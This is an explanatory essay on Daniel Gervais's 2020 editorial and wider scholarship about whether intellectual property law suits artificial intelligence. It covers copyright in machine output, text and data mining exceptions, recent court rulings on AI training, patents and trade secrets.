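# Daniel Gervais on whether intellectual property law is ready for artificial intelligence

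## The 2020 editorial and the law it addressed

Intellectual property law gives people exclusive rights over intangible things such as books, songs, inventions, brand names and confidential know-how. It developed on the assumption that humans create these things. In February 2020, Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, published a short editorial on whether this law is ready for artificial intelligence.

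*Is Intellectual Property Law Ready for Artificial Intelligence?* (2020) is on pages 117–118 of volume 69, issue 2, of GRUR International, a journal of European and international intellectual property law. The German Association for the Protection of Intellectual Property publishes the journal with the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition. The contents page of GRUR International (2020) lists the piece under "Editorial", ahead of the research articles. No open copy seems to exist, so the arguments below come from Gervais's longer works of 2019 and 2020, which treat the same subject in full.

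Gervais had already addressed the copyright question in a May 2019 blog post, *Can Machines be Authors?* (Gervais, 2019). He concluded that once a machine makes the relevant choices, the texts, pictures and music it produces belong to the public domain, where anyone may use them freely.

### Gervais's earlier work

Gervais had first written on the problem almost thirty years before, in a 1991 paper on how international copyright law protects works created with or by computers. He sorted the roles a computer can play into three: tool, assistant and autonomous "creator". His example of autonomy was a randomizer program, which lets chance settle the result. The distinction matters because copyright follows the person who shaped the work. Someone who types a novel on a word processor is plainly its author, but if a program picks the notes of a tune by chance, it is doubtful that anybody composed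 it. Gervais (2020), in *The Machine as Author*, credits Karl Milde with raising computer authorship and inventorship earlier, in 1969, and Pamela Samuelson with a "prescient" 1986 article on who should own computer-generated works.

Between 1991 and 2019, Gervais changed his reason for calling a machine autonomous. A randomizer is autonomous only in that nobody picks the outcome. In the 2019 post, he argues that the automated decisions of AI systems add "unpredictability—but not randomness", and that this breaks the causal link between the output and the programmer, the user or any other person. In *The Machine as Author*, an article in the Iowa Law Review, he calls this break the autonomy threshold. A machine crosses it when it is no longer a tool in its user's hands or a reflection of its human-written program.

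Gervais spent much of his career between those dates working on international rules. According to bepress' *About Daniel J Gervais*, he took an active part in negotiating TRIPS, the treaty that sets minimum standards of intellectual property protection for members of the World Trade Organization. He then ran copyright projects at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, where he prepared studies on the impact of digital technology. His *Curriculum Vitae* also lists computer science studies in Montreal, which is unusual for a copyright lawyer of his generation. Vanderbilt Law School's *Who We Are* states that he currently holds the Milton R. Underwood Chair in Law and directs the school's Intellectual Property Program.

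He was also an associate reporter, one of the drafters, of the first Restatement of copyright law. A Restatement is a systematic account of American law on a subject, written chiefly for judges, who are free to follow it or not. Work began in 2014, and members of the American Law Institute, which produces Restatements, voted to approve this one on May 20, 2025, according to the institute's *Restatement of the Law, Copyright Is Approved* (2025). The role reflects his standing as a copyright scholar, but it does not make his views on machines the institute's, since several reporters shared the drafting under Christopher Sprigman of New York University.

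### Copyright, patents and trade secrets

In *Checklist of Issues on Generative IP*, Gervais (2023) names copyright, trademarks, patents, trade secrets and the right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their name and likeness, as rights that AI affects. Three of these matter most for AI's training data and output.

| | Copyright | Patent | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects | Works such as texts, music, pictures, films and software | Inventions: technical products and processes | Confidential technical or business information |
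| Requires | Originality | Novelty, an inventive step, practical use and a public description | Secrecy, value that comes from secrecy, and reasonable steps to keep it |
| Goes first to | The author or, in some countries, the author's employer | The inventor, or someone who takes over the inventor's right, after an application to a patent office | Whoever lawfully controls the information |
| Lasts | Usually the author's life plus 70 years in the United States and the EU | Generally 20 years from filing | As long as the secret holds |

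Copyright requires originality, but the standard is low. A work must come from its author and show at least a little creativity. It need not be good or the first of its kind. The US Supreme Court set this standard in 1991 in *Feist*, a case about the white pages of a telephone directory. Compiling the listings had taken effort, but putting every subscriber in alphabetical order involved no creativity, so the court refused protection. Gervais compared national versions of this idea in a 2002 article, *Feist Goes Global*, which the Chief Justice of Canada later cited. He reads originality as the presence of creative choices by a human author, such as a novelist's decision about how a character dies. Choices that are routine, like sorting names from A to Z, or dictated by function, tools or convention do not count.

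A patent examiner compares an invention with the prior art, which is everything already public anywhere. The invention is not new if a single earlier document already describes it. If none does, the examiner asks whether it would have been obvious to a skilled person, an imaginary practitioner with knowledge of the field and ordinary ability in it. An invention that is not obvious in this sense involves an inventive step, which American law calls nonobviousness. A successful applicant can stop others from using the invention, even someone who came up with it independently. Under copyright, by contrast, an author who writes the same lines as another without copying them does not infringe.

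In exchange for this stronger right, the patent applicant must tell the public how the invention works. A firm that instead keeps its training data or its model's inner settings as trade secrets can do so indefinitely, but it has no claim against a competitor who works out the same thing honestly. Trade secret law also protects the holder of information regardless of who or what produced it, while copyright and patent law start with a person who is the author or inventor. A formula that a machine finds can therefore be a trade secret even if nobody qualifies as its inventor.

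Gervais's main argument concerns copyright. He suggests that some of its conclusions could also apply to patents, but notes that patent law has its own doctrines.

### How a machine comes to produce something

Gervais divides the process into three steps to find where the law applies to the technology: people write code, the machine learns from data, and the machine produces an output. He calls the output a "production", meaning something that did not exist before. The term leaves open whether the output is a copyrighted work, a patentable invention or neither.

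The first step raises the fewest difficulties. Copyright in computer code belongs to the programmers or their employer. Software patents are harder to get in the United States. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Alice* (2014), courts revived a doctrine under which a method is presumed ineligible if a person could perform it mentally. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that processes automating human tasks can still qualify if the applicant claims them properly. Gervais says copyright protects the code only if humans wrote it. That was still largely the case in 2020, but he expected it to change and pointed to Bayou, a program that studied code on GitHub in order to write its own.

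In the second step the machine works through examples. From thousands of pictures that people have labelled as cats or dogs, it picks out patterns that let it classify new pictures. Deep learning does this with layered algorithms, often with little direct human input. One system processed a vast number of unlabelled YouTube videos and came to recognize cat faces without anyone telling it what a cat was. Gervais is wary of the word "learning" because it makes people more likely to see the machine as doing a human task. He cites an experiment in which participants hesitated to destroy a robot after hearing that its name was Frank.

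The first of two legal questions is whether a company needs permission to train a machine on copyrighted books. Nearly all novels from the last 70 years are still in copyright, so if a company trains a machine on all of them, their authors may want payment or a veto. *The Machine as Author* sets this question aside, apart from a note on the 2015 Google Books ruling. In that case, a federal appeals court held that scanning millions of books to make them searchable was fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without a licence. The court did not say how far a company may commercially exploit what it extracts from the books. Gervais discusses the treatment of such collections at length in *Exploring the Interfaces Between Big Data and Intellectual Property Law*.

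Gervais also places the output at least one degree away from the people who wrote the code, because the machine forms its own patterns from the data. The example of the cats and dogs suggests that the separation is not always so clear, since someone labelled those pictures, and someone usually decides what goes into a training collection. But these decisions concern the collection as a whole, and choosing ten thousand songs is far removed from choosing the third note of a new one. Gervais's argument requires only this distance between choosing the training data and choosing the details of the output, and on this point it looks sound.

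The third step is the output. A machine can analyse pop music to find which features of melody, harmony and pitch go with success, and then write a song intended to be a hit. A laboratory funded by Sony had already produced "Daddy's Car", a song in the style of the Beatles. Other systems paired two programs. One generated new images, and the other assessed whether each image looked as if it came from the training set, giving feedback that improved the next attempt. In October 2018 a picture made this way sold at auction for $432,500, against an estimate of about $10,000.

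When money is at stake, the programmer, the machine's owner and its user all have reason to claim rights in what the machine produces, while competitors have reason to want it free for anyone to use. The law must first decide whether any right exists and, if so, who holds it. The machine itself is unlikely to hold it. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), an American appeals court held that a monkey had no standing to claim copyright, and Gervais finds it hard to see how a program could do better. He also thinks it is a fiction to treat a human as the author of the machine's pop song. A programmer may be able to switch the machine off or rewrite it, but Gervais doubts that this control makes the programmer the author of its work.

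The scheme's three steps leave out what the user does, such as asking for a particular picture, rejecting nine versions and reworking the tenth. This gap is easier to see now than it was in 2020. Gervais does mention users in his definition of the autonomy threshold, and he discusses joint productions of human and machine separately. But the three steps alone are not a complete account of how AI productions arise, because they omit the stage at which a person is most likely to make creative choices.

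### The policy debate of 2019 and 2020

The editorial appeared during an international consultation. WIPO held a "Conversation" on intellectual property and AI in September 2019, then published a draft issues paper and called for comments. The call drew more than 250 submissions. WIPO held an event on copyright in the age of AI in February 2020, the month of the editorial, and a second Conversation in July. The consultation gathered questions and opinions but did not put treaty text before governments. Drexl and Hilty (2020) and their colleagues at the institute that collaborates on GRUR International responded on February 11 with the nine-page *Comments of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition*.

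In 2018 the Artificial Inventor Project filed two patent applications, in the United Kingdom and at the European Patent Office, for inventions that it attributed to an AI system called DABUS. Both offices had refused them by the time the editorial came out. Ryan Abbott, who leads the project, and Rothman describe it as a way to promote discussion and obtain guidance on whether the law can protect what AI generates.

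Gervais wrote a study for the European Commission with Bernt Hugenholtz and João Pedro Quintais of the Institute for Information Law (IViR) in Amsterdam. They examined whether European law suited creations and inventions made with the aid of AI. According to IViR's summary, they found that AI could not yet create or invent fully autonomously, so European copyright and patent law needed only limited changes in the short term. The study came out on November 25, 2020, and the Commission adopted its conclusions in an action plan the same day.

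That finding is in slight tension with *The Machine as Author*, published in July, which is about autonomous machine productions. The two are compatible if the article states a rule for machines past the autonomy threshold and the study found that none had yet fully crossed it. On that reading, though, the case for leaving European law mostly unchanged depended on what AI could do in 2020.

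## Data, patents and trade secrets: the 2019 survey and what followed

An AI system needs data before it can produce anything, and that data may belong to somebody. Gervais takes up this problem in *Exploring the Interfaces Between Big Data and Intellectual Property Law* (2019), which also covers patents and trade secrets. He is not convinced that companies need new rights to encourage them to collect data, and asks whether such rights would be like giving trees an incentive to grow leaves in the spring. Companies may collect the data anyway, and the new rights would make everyone else pay for licences.

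### Rights in datasets

Each entry in an encyclopaedia has its own copyright, and the publisher has a separate one in the selection and arrangement of the entries if this involved creative choices. TRIPS gives the same kind of protection to compilations of data. Databases of the 1990s could sometimes qualify because they had an index or some other designed structure. But Google, Facebook and Amazon found that such databases could not handle their volumes of data, and they turned to software that stores data much more loosely. Gervais doubts that these newer collections contain any creative selection or arrangement. Google's millions of scanned books, for example, are basically searchable text. The effort of assembling such collections doesn't qualify them for copyright either, as the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in *Football Dataco* (2012), much as the US Supreme Court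 had in *Feist*.

This reasoning is weaker for a carefully chosen training set. A company that picks a few thousand texts for their style may well be making creative choices. But its copyright would cover only the selection, and a competitor could take individual texts without infringing it.

The EU also has a database right, which rewards investment instead of creativity. A database maker who has invested in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of them. In 2004, in cases about horse races and football fixtures, the Court of Justice held that money spent on finding existing material counts towards the right, but not money spent on creating it. A football league therefore can't claim the right based on what it spent planning the season.

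Gervais infers that the right probably doesn't cover what a machine generates from its analysis of other data. He also relies on Bernt Hugenholtz, who argues that raw machine-generated data also fail the requirement that the contents be systematically arranged and individually accessible. But Matthias Leistner, another scholar of database law, warned in 2018 against the sweeping conclusion that the right typically excludes all sensor and other machine-generated data. Caution is reasonable because a thermometer in a car creates a reading, but can also be said to obtain a temperature that was already there.

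The distinction favours companies that collect web pages for training, since they seek out texts that other people have written. Their main obstacle is the requirement that the material be arranged systematically. The European Commission considered a new right for data producers in 2017, but its April 2018 plan for a European data space did not mention one.

### Mining works that belong to others

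Even if nobody has rights in a dataset as a whole, each novel, photograph and song in it keeps its own copyright. Text and data mining normally involves copying these works, so several countries had created copyright exceptions for it by 2019. Gervais draws on the laws of Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Japan to pose five questions for any legislature that wants to create such an exception.

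| Question | An existing answer | Gervais's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the author's rights does the exception limit? | Japan: reproduction and adaptation | Preferably all of them, by treating mining as non-infringing |
| Can a contract override the exception? | United Kingdom: no | No |
| Must the material come from a lawful source? | France: yes | Exclude only sources that users know to be illegal, or would know but for gross negligence |
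| Who may receive the material? | Germany: a limited circle of joint researchers, and people checking their work | It depends on the purpose; Germany's research exception would not cover showing snippets to the public |
| Must the purpose be non-commercial? | Germany: yes | Left open; "commercial" could describe the organisation or the particular use |

Gervais takes a middle position on whether works must come from lawful sources to be mined. Requiring a legitimate source seems reasonable, but people can't always tell whether a copy is legal, and it may be even harder for a machine. If the source is abroad, the copy's legality may also depend on foreign law. He leaves open whether someone entitled to mine a work may break a technical lock that prevents it.

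The EU was still debating its copyright exceptions for text and data mining when Gervais wrote. The directive it adopted later in 2019 has one exception for scientific research and another that also covers commercial mining. Right holders can opt out of the second by reserving their rights, for instance in machine-readable form on a website.

### The three-step test

TRIPS and the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, limit the copyright exceptions that countries can create. An exception must be confined to certain special cases, must not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the right holder's legitimate interests.

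A World Trade Organization panel decided in 2000 that an exception limited to "certain special cases" must be narrow in both scope and reach. Gervais thinks a data-mining exception with a clear purpose and reasonable limits would probably meet that standard.

*Normal exploitation* includes any way of earning money from a work that has, or is likely to acquire, considerable economic or practical importance. An exception allowing a company to scan and publish whole libraries of books still on sale would therefore fail. Gervais argues that mining is different because it looks for ideas in works and doesn't convey the author's expression to anyone. It also can't function if the company needs a separate licence for every work, because nobody can negotiate with millions of authors one at a time, the way a film producer negotiates with one novelist. He points to the Google Books ruling, in which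 the court accepted that snippets might cost authors some sales. A reader who needs only a date may find it in a snippet and not buy the book, but copyright doesn't protect the date.

The word "unreasonable" in "unreasonable prejudice" implies that some harm is acceptable. The 2000 panel set the limit at an unreasonable loss of income. Payment reduces that loss, so it can save an exception that would otherwise fail the test. A country may, for example, have to combine a right to make private copies with a levy that compensates authors. Gervais imagines a search engine that can find every 20th-century novel featuring a poisoning, Pontius Pilate and a cat. If it then displayed the full text of a novel that is no longer on sale, the copyright owner could reasonably expect payment. A compulsory licence would permit the display without the owner's consent, in return for adequate compensation.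 Two years later, *TRIPS Meets Big Data* (Gervais 2021) considered how the test might apply to a mining exception under TRIPS.

*Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room*, a 2026 Wolters Kluwer blog post summarising a longer academic article, gives a stricter reading. On this reading, payment can't save an exception that conflicts with normal exploitation, because the exception fails before unreasonable prejudice is considered. Gervais's account is compatible with this, since he too discusses payment only under the last condition, unreasonable prejudice. The two accounts differ on how AI affects the market. According to the post, training can conflict with normal exploitation if the resulting system floods a market with substitutes for human works, even if no single output infringes copyright.

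Gervais foresaw this competition, warning early in the 2019 article that machines will produce free goods that compete with works people make for money. But he raises it only as a reason to think about copyright in machine output, and does not return to it when he applies the three-step test to mining. This omission is the main weakness of his analysis. The claim that mining only looks for ideas is much more accurate for a tool that searches medical papers for drug interactions than for a system that learns from novels to write new ones.

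Wolters Kluwer's post proposes a three-part scheme instead. Training with effective safeguards against substitution could go ahead freely, as could non-commercial research. Most commercial training would require a levy. Training would need the author's permission if its outputs did little to transform the originals and competed with them at scale, or if it used datasets made specifically for AI training. The post also criticises the EU opt-out because a machine-readable notice looks like a formality, and the Berne Convention forbids making authors complete formalities before they can exercise their rights. The British government had favoured a similar opt-out but dropped the plan in March 2026 after a consultation that drew 11,520 responses.

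### How courts have treated training

The United States has no specific mining exception, so its courts apply fair use. They weigh four factors. The two that have mattered most for AI are whether the use is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose, and how it affects the market for the original.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California found that training a language model on books was highly transformative, according to Mass Law Blog. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup held that the training was fair use. But he considered Anthropic's central library of pirated books separately, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) explains, and did not excuse it. That part of the case concerned lawful sources, one of Gervais's five questions. Anthropic later settled with authors and publishers for $1.5 billion, according to Law360's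 *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

Meta won *Kadrey v. Meta* against thirteen authors, but on narrow grounds. Judge Chhabria held that, because the use was so transformative, the authors needed a decisive win on market harm. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) notes that the record contained no evidence of such harm. He also said that fair use could be defeated in another case by what Mass Law Blog calls "market dilution," in which a model lets others saturate the market with close substitutes for an author's work, even if it never reproduces the author's prose. In June 2026 the authors asked for permission to appeal, citing conflicting rulings, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

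The first appeals ruling on AI training, issued on September 29, 2026, went against the AI company, Ross Intelligence. Ross had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a question and four to six passages labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor took many of the questions from headnotes, which are short summaries of legal points written by editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that the 2,243 headnotes at issue were original and that Ross's use of them was not fair use, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used them for a very similar purpose.

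The case is hard to reconcile with the idea that mining is harmless as long as it conveys no expression. Ross lost even though its system never showed users a headnote, only passages from court opinions, which nobody owns. Gervais's account of normal exploitation can explain this result because he rules out exceptions that let users compete with the right holder. But under that explanation, competition matters more than whether the system extracts ideas or expression.

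It is less clear what *Ross* means for language models. Before the ruling, Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross's system was not generative, the headnotes involved little creativity, and the two products competed more directly than in the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, but lawyers expected its reasoning to be tested in other cases almost immediately.

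Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents right holders, Madigan welcomes the fair use analysis (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's handling of merger, the doctrine that denies copyright when there are very few ways to express an idea. That objection has some force, because an editor who must summarise a judge's point accurately and briefly has little room for creativity.

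Gervais has also moved towards licensing. Gervais, Marmanis and colleagues (2024), in *The Heart of the Matter*, examine how language models use protected works. Two of the four authors work for Copyright Clearance Center, which sells collective licences and so stands to gain from the licensing they recommend. In an excerpt, *Copyright, AI Training, and LLMs*, Gervais and colleagues accept that some training may be fair use. But they would not excuse a model that takes in scientific articles and repeats them on demand, or one that trains on all of Taylor Swift's music to make free songs like hers in a way that infringes her rights. They argue that turning text into tokens and storing the relationships between words can involve both copying and adaptation. They also mention Gervais's proposal for talks on revising the Berne Convention.

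The 2024 article mainly proposes direct deals for valuable collections and voluntary collective licences for everything else. This partly meets Gervais's 2019 objection, because a single collective licence can cover thousands of works without separate negotiations. The emphasis has still changed, since in 2019 he wanted an exception for mining, with payment for uses that went further, whereas the 2024 article presents licensing as the way to resolve the uncertainty.

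Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, takes the opposite view in the consolidated copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York. He argues that content licensing "at internet scale is impossible", and that licences bought for access or to avoid lawsuits don't prove that a wider market exists. The scale problem is serious because a collective licence covers only the works its members bring to it, and the web contains billions of pages whose authors have never joined a collective. But this doesn't show that licensing fails for books, news archives or recorded music, where publishers and labels manage large catalogues. The $1.5 billion settlement is weak evidence for either side, since Judge Alsup had already found the training fair and the remaining dispute was over pirated copies.

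Williams (2026) reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that American courts had still not settled the question by November 5, 2026. In Europe, *Like Company v. Google* concerns Google's chatbot and press publishers' rights. Bonadio (2026) writes in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* that it is the first case before the Court of Justice on how the 2019 directive applies to language models.

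### Patents when machines can guess the next invention

A patent application ends with claims, which define what the owner can stop others from doing. Software can search existing patents and technical literature for variations on an invention and add them to the claims. Gervais cites a company called Cloem, which used computers to compose thousands of claims. An applicant could then obtain rights over things they never invented and couldn't make. That might do little harm if the owner licensed the patent to a capable manufacturer. But it could suit patent trolls, who buy or obtain patents mainly to demand money from other companies.

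The same software can be used against patents. If its operator publishes the variations without trying to patent them, they may become prior art, which would prevent anyone from patenting them later. The All Prior Art project set out to do this. Gervais expected machines to become good at predicting the next small improvement to products such as car brakes and toothbrushes. Since very few patents cover ground-breaking advances, publishing small improvements in bulk could block patents on many of the kinds of inventions that people patent today.

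Publication alone may not be enough to defeat a later patent. An earlier document normally does so only if it tells a skilled person enough to make the invention. If a machine prints "toothbrush with a curved handle and a pressure sensor" a million times with different parts, the text may not describe how to make any of them. Gervais thinks patent offices and courts might use this requirement to limit machine-made prior art, partly to protect the patent system. A person who later provides a fuller description could then still get a patent.

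Predictions could threaten patents even if nobody publishes them. A patent requires an inventive step, and Gervais asks, without answering, whether something obvious to a machine is also obvious in law. The answer probably depends largely on which tools the law assumes its hypothetical skilled person has. If so, patents become harder to get as AI tools spread, because whatever a system readily suggests is within the ordinary reach of engineers who routinely ask it for possible improvements. When only one company has such a system, its suggestions reveal little about what an ordinary engineer would find obvious.

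Suppose an AI system studies thousands of recently patented drug molecules, designs new ones and predicts how well they will work. If its operator publishes the new molecules, a drug company may be unable to patent any of them, but it would still have to pay for clinical trials. If the operator patents them instead, the company may need permission even to test them. In either case, the company may decide that the trials aren't worth the money.

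Gervais considers data exclusivity a partial solution. It stops competitors from relying on a company's trial data to get their own products approved, so it rewards testing regardless of who designed the molecule. But it hardly exists outside medicines and agricultural chemicals, so makers of brakes or toothbrushes would get nothing from it. He also suggests that if machines came to invent far faster than people ever have, the law might have to reward the first to develop an invention instead of the first to disclose it. This would raise new questions, such as whether a working prototype is enough or the product has to reach the market.

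He admits that part of this discussion is speculation. He forecast that machines would mostly make incremental inventions, though perhaps at an unprecedented pace. AI systems can now help design new proteins, and laboratory tests have confirmed that some bind to their intended targets. This is close to his example of the molecules. A new protein that binds to a known target can still be an incremental step, so these results don't refute his forecast, but they do make the problem of prior art more pressing. A published protein sequence gives a skilled laboratory much of what it needs to make the protein, so it would be harder to dismiss as an empty prediction than a list of toothbrush parts.

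### Secrecy as protection for data

A company can avoid most of these uncertainties by keeping its data secret through technical locks and confidentiality agreements with employees, suppliers and customers. Contracts bind only the people who sign them, but trade secret law also gives the company a claim against outsiders who obtain the data dishonestly. Gervais points out that a competitor may then have to build its own collection to win customers. Secrecy can give a company much of the advantage it may not get from copyright or the database right.

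Gervais thinks that trade secret law may well also protect what a machine learns from the data. For example, a retailer might analyse its customers' purchases and keep only a table showing which preferences go together. Privacy law's restrictions on the original data may no longer apply to that table, which he recognises as a source of tension.

Secrecy is less useful when a company has to release information to profit from it. A stock-market prediction, for example, may be very valuable for an hour but worthless the next day. For such information, Gervais looks to the American tort of misappropriation, which can protect "hot news" for a short time, and to European rules against parasitic competition.

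All this can protect large companies too well. If a few of them hold the most useful data, customers and competitors may come to depend on them, and Gervais accepts that governments may sometimes have to intervene. Secrecy also weakens the rights of authors whose works are in the data. A novelist who can't see a training set may never learn that her book is in it. It is also very hard to check whether a company in another country has respected an opt-out, according to Wolters Kluwer's post.

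## The 2020 argument against copyright in machine output

In *The Machine as Author*, Gervais argues that existing copyright law does not cover output when the machine made the relevant choices, and that lawmakers should not extend the law to cover it. He begins with the four arguments for protection that other scholars had made most often or most skilfully.

### Four arguments for protection

Gervais is right that the value of machine output does little by itself to settle whether copyright should protect it. Some output is worth money, and it can seem unfair that a competitor may take it for free. An English judge gave the classic statement of this intuition in 1916, when he remarked that what is worth copying is worth protecting. Gervais quickly dismisses it because benefiting from someone else's effort isn't illegal in itself, and copyright law deliberately allows it in some cases, such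 as parody.

A variation of this argument concerns distribution. Denicola (2016), in *Ex Machina*, defends copyright in computer-generated works partly because people need an incentive to publish them, even if a computer can write them without one. Gervais answers that nobody has shown that publishers need this incentive. He cites a study by Paul Heald, which found that publishers did not neglect popular novels after the copyright expired. But those novels were already known to sell. A publisher takes a greater risk in promoting an unknown machine-written novel that any rival may reprint the next day.

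Gervais takes the argument about competition more seriously. If machine-made music is free and human music is not, buyers may choose the free music, so copyright in both would put them on an equal footing. The competition had already begun in journalism, where the Washington Post's automated reporter had reportedly published 850 articles in a year. Gervais replies that listeners already get plenty of free music on YouTube. He adds that human progress depends on humans, so the law should offer incentives for authorship only to them. This doesn't fully answer the economic argument, because someone who wants songwriters to earn a living could agree and still want machine songs to cost money. A better reply is that copyright would hardly raise their price, since anyone can generate another song for almost nothing. Copyright might even increase the supply of machine songs. According to the UK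 government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), many respondents to its consultation feared that protection would help AI content flood the market.

The argument from artistic merit is weaker because, as Gervais points out, it confuses quality with authorship. It holds that American courts, which have refused since 1903 to make copyright depend on a work's quality, shouldn't reject a machine's poem as inferior. But even a clumsy poem gets copyright because a person wrote it, so a machine-generated poem may not qualify however good it is.

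The last argument for copyright is that a human can stand in as the author. In older cases, that author seemed easy to identify. The user of a word processor was the author of the text, and the programmer of a 1980s arcade game had created the images and sounds that players saw and heard. Gervais argues that deep learning is unlike either case. The programmer cannot foresee the output any better than anyone else, so a copyright would over-reward the programmer, as Pamela Samuelson wrote in 1986. This is convincing about programmers but less so about users, who can inspect the output, reject it and ask for changes before publishing.

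Some scholars would reach the same result by treating the machine as an employee under work made for hire, the American rule that makes an employer, such as a film studio, the legal author of what its employees create. Gervais objects that the rule transfers rights in human creativity from one person to another, and the machine's output would involve no human creativity. This is a good objection to relying on the present statute, but a legislature could still create a new legal fiction.

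### Authors, liability and creative choices

Gervais begins his own case with the history of copyright. From the sixteenth century, English law protected publishers. Only members of their guild, the Stationers' Company, could register books, which also helped the Crown control what people read. Parliament refused to renew the system in 1694. The publishers' monopoly was unpopular, so they asked for new protection in the name of authors. The Statute of Anne of 1710 gave authors, or whoever bought their rights, the exclusive right to print a book for 14 years, and the first American federal statute copied it closely. Gervais concedes that if copyright had remained a publishers' right, the case for protecting machine output would be easier to make.

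This history shows that lawmakers put human authors at the centre of copyright, but not that they considered and rejected non-human ones. Modern copyright also protects more than creativity. According to the UK government, British law gives the producer of a sound recording a copyright regardless of human creativity, so a recording of birdsong gets much the same protection as one of music. An AI-generated song can therefore lack copyright as a composition even though the recording of it has one.

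The second part of the case links rights to responsibility. Around the time of the Statute of Anne, Daniel Defoe argued that if the law could punish writers for what they published, it should also let them profit from it. Gervais builds on this to argue that nobody should hold copyright in a text unless they are also answerable for it, for instance if it is libellous. A machine can't be answerable, and he doubts that programmers, owners and users would accept responsibility for everything their machines produce. Work made for hire meets this condition, since an employer is usually liable for a libel that an employee writes on the job.

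This argument works against machines holding copyright but is much weaker against users holding it. Someone who publishes a machine's false accusation against a neighbour can hardly escape a libel claim by blaming the software, so a user who claims the copyright may well carry the liability too. But liability doesn't prove that the user is the author, since a newspaper may be liable for an anonymous letter that it printed but didn't write.

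Gervais relies most heavily on originality. He accepts that a machine can choose one word over another and that its choices may look creative, but he denies that this is enough for originality. In one test, adults trying to tell human poems from machine poems were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Gervais rejects such a "copyright Turing test" because copyright depends on how a work came about, and he thinks the process must be human. He also draws on Carys Craig and Ian Kerr, who regard authorship as communication between people. *Impossibility of Emergent Works* (2023) similarly concludes that without a human author there is no original expression to protect.

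Gervais's argument risks circularity. He criticises the reasoning that creativity is human, a machine isn't human, and therefore a machine can't create. Yet under his own test, a choice that would count if a person made it doesn't count if a machine made it. He can avoid the circularity because his claim is about which choices the law has reason to reward, not about the nature of creativity. The claim therefore depends on his account of what copyright is for.

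Gervais also answers an argument based on derivative works, such as translations and film adaptations. Annemarie Bridy had written that all culture derives from earlier culture, which might suggest that machines do what human authors have always done. Gervais uses a narrower legal meaning, in which a derivative work reuses another author's creative choices. A translator, for example, keeps the novelist's plot, structure and metaphors even if every word changes. A deep learning system finds patterns across many works and builds something from them, which Gervais does not regard as derivation in this sense. Even if it were, a derivative work needs its own originality to get copyright, so the question of human choices would remain.

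The claim that machine output isn't derivative is too broad. A system asked for a sequel to a famous novel may reuse the novel's characters and plot, regardless of the patterns it found in training. Gervais and his co-authors moved closer to this view in 2024, when they argued that training itself can involve adaptation.

### Who needs the incentive?

Copyright is supposed to encourage people to create. Gervais argues that a machine needs no such encouragement because it simply runs its code. The programmers already have copyright in that code, and he sees no reason to give them a further right in everything the code produces.

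He also fears that rewarding machine output would reduce human creation. Borrowing loosely from information theory, he compares poor machine-made material to noise that drowns out a signal. In his view, journalists and artists help people understand their world, and a society that lost its professional writers would be poorer. He presents this as a belief about human progress and does not try to measure the effect.

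Machines don't respond to royalties, but the companies that train them and the people who direct them do. Gervais responds to this objection that developers can earn money by meeting their customers' needs, and that nobody has shown copyright in the output to be a good incentive for them.

The limited evidence available supports Gervais on developers. OpenAI told the UK government that removing British protection for computer-generated works would not affect it, because it claims no copyright in its models' output. The government also notes that the United States and China attract more AI investment than Britain without such protection. This is weaker evidence, since investment depends on many other things and Chinese courts have protected some AI-generated images.

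The position of users is less clear. About a third of those responding to the consultation's online survey said how removing protection would affect their own organisation, and 41% of these expected some harm. The most common worry in their written answers was confusion rather than lost investment. A designer who spends two weeks directing an image generator may still care a great deal about whether a rival can copy the result. Gervais's approach would protect whatever the designer personally chose, but not the time or the subscription fee. This is consistent with how copyright treats human work, since *Feist* held that a telephone company's effort in compiling a directory did not earn protection. It doesn't show that the designer would do the work without protection.

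### Denicola's alternative and the British rule

Denicola would give the copyright to the person who sets the computer to work. He accepts that a human must own the right, since computers can't own property, but rejects the requirement that a human create the expression. He argues that this requirement denies copyright to a growing number of works that readers can't distinguish from human ones in substance or value. The American statute doesn't define "author", and he thinks the constitutional term is broad enough to include someone who starts the process.

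Gervais finds support in cases about books that people said they had received from spiritual beings. In 2000, one American judge suggested that dictation from a non-human source should not prevent copyright. He answers that the courts in all these cases found a human source for the written words. The cases are therefore poor evidence about a text that no human composed.

Other critics deny that a machine can displace its user as author. Hedrick, in comments to the US Patent and Trademark Office, concludes that no amount of reliance on an algorithm should defeat a person's claim to authorship, at least with current and foreseeable technology. Grimmelmann (2016), in *There's No Such Thing as a Computer-Authored Work*, points out that an author can be creative in choosing rules and then leave a computer to carry them out. A composer might devise a rule for varying a melody and let a program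 write out the variations. This argument seriously challenges any test based on unpredictability, because an artist who throws paint at a canvas can't foresee every splash either. It is less persuasive for someone who types one sentence into a system, because the system's rules came from its training and not from that person.

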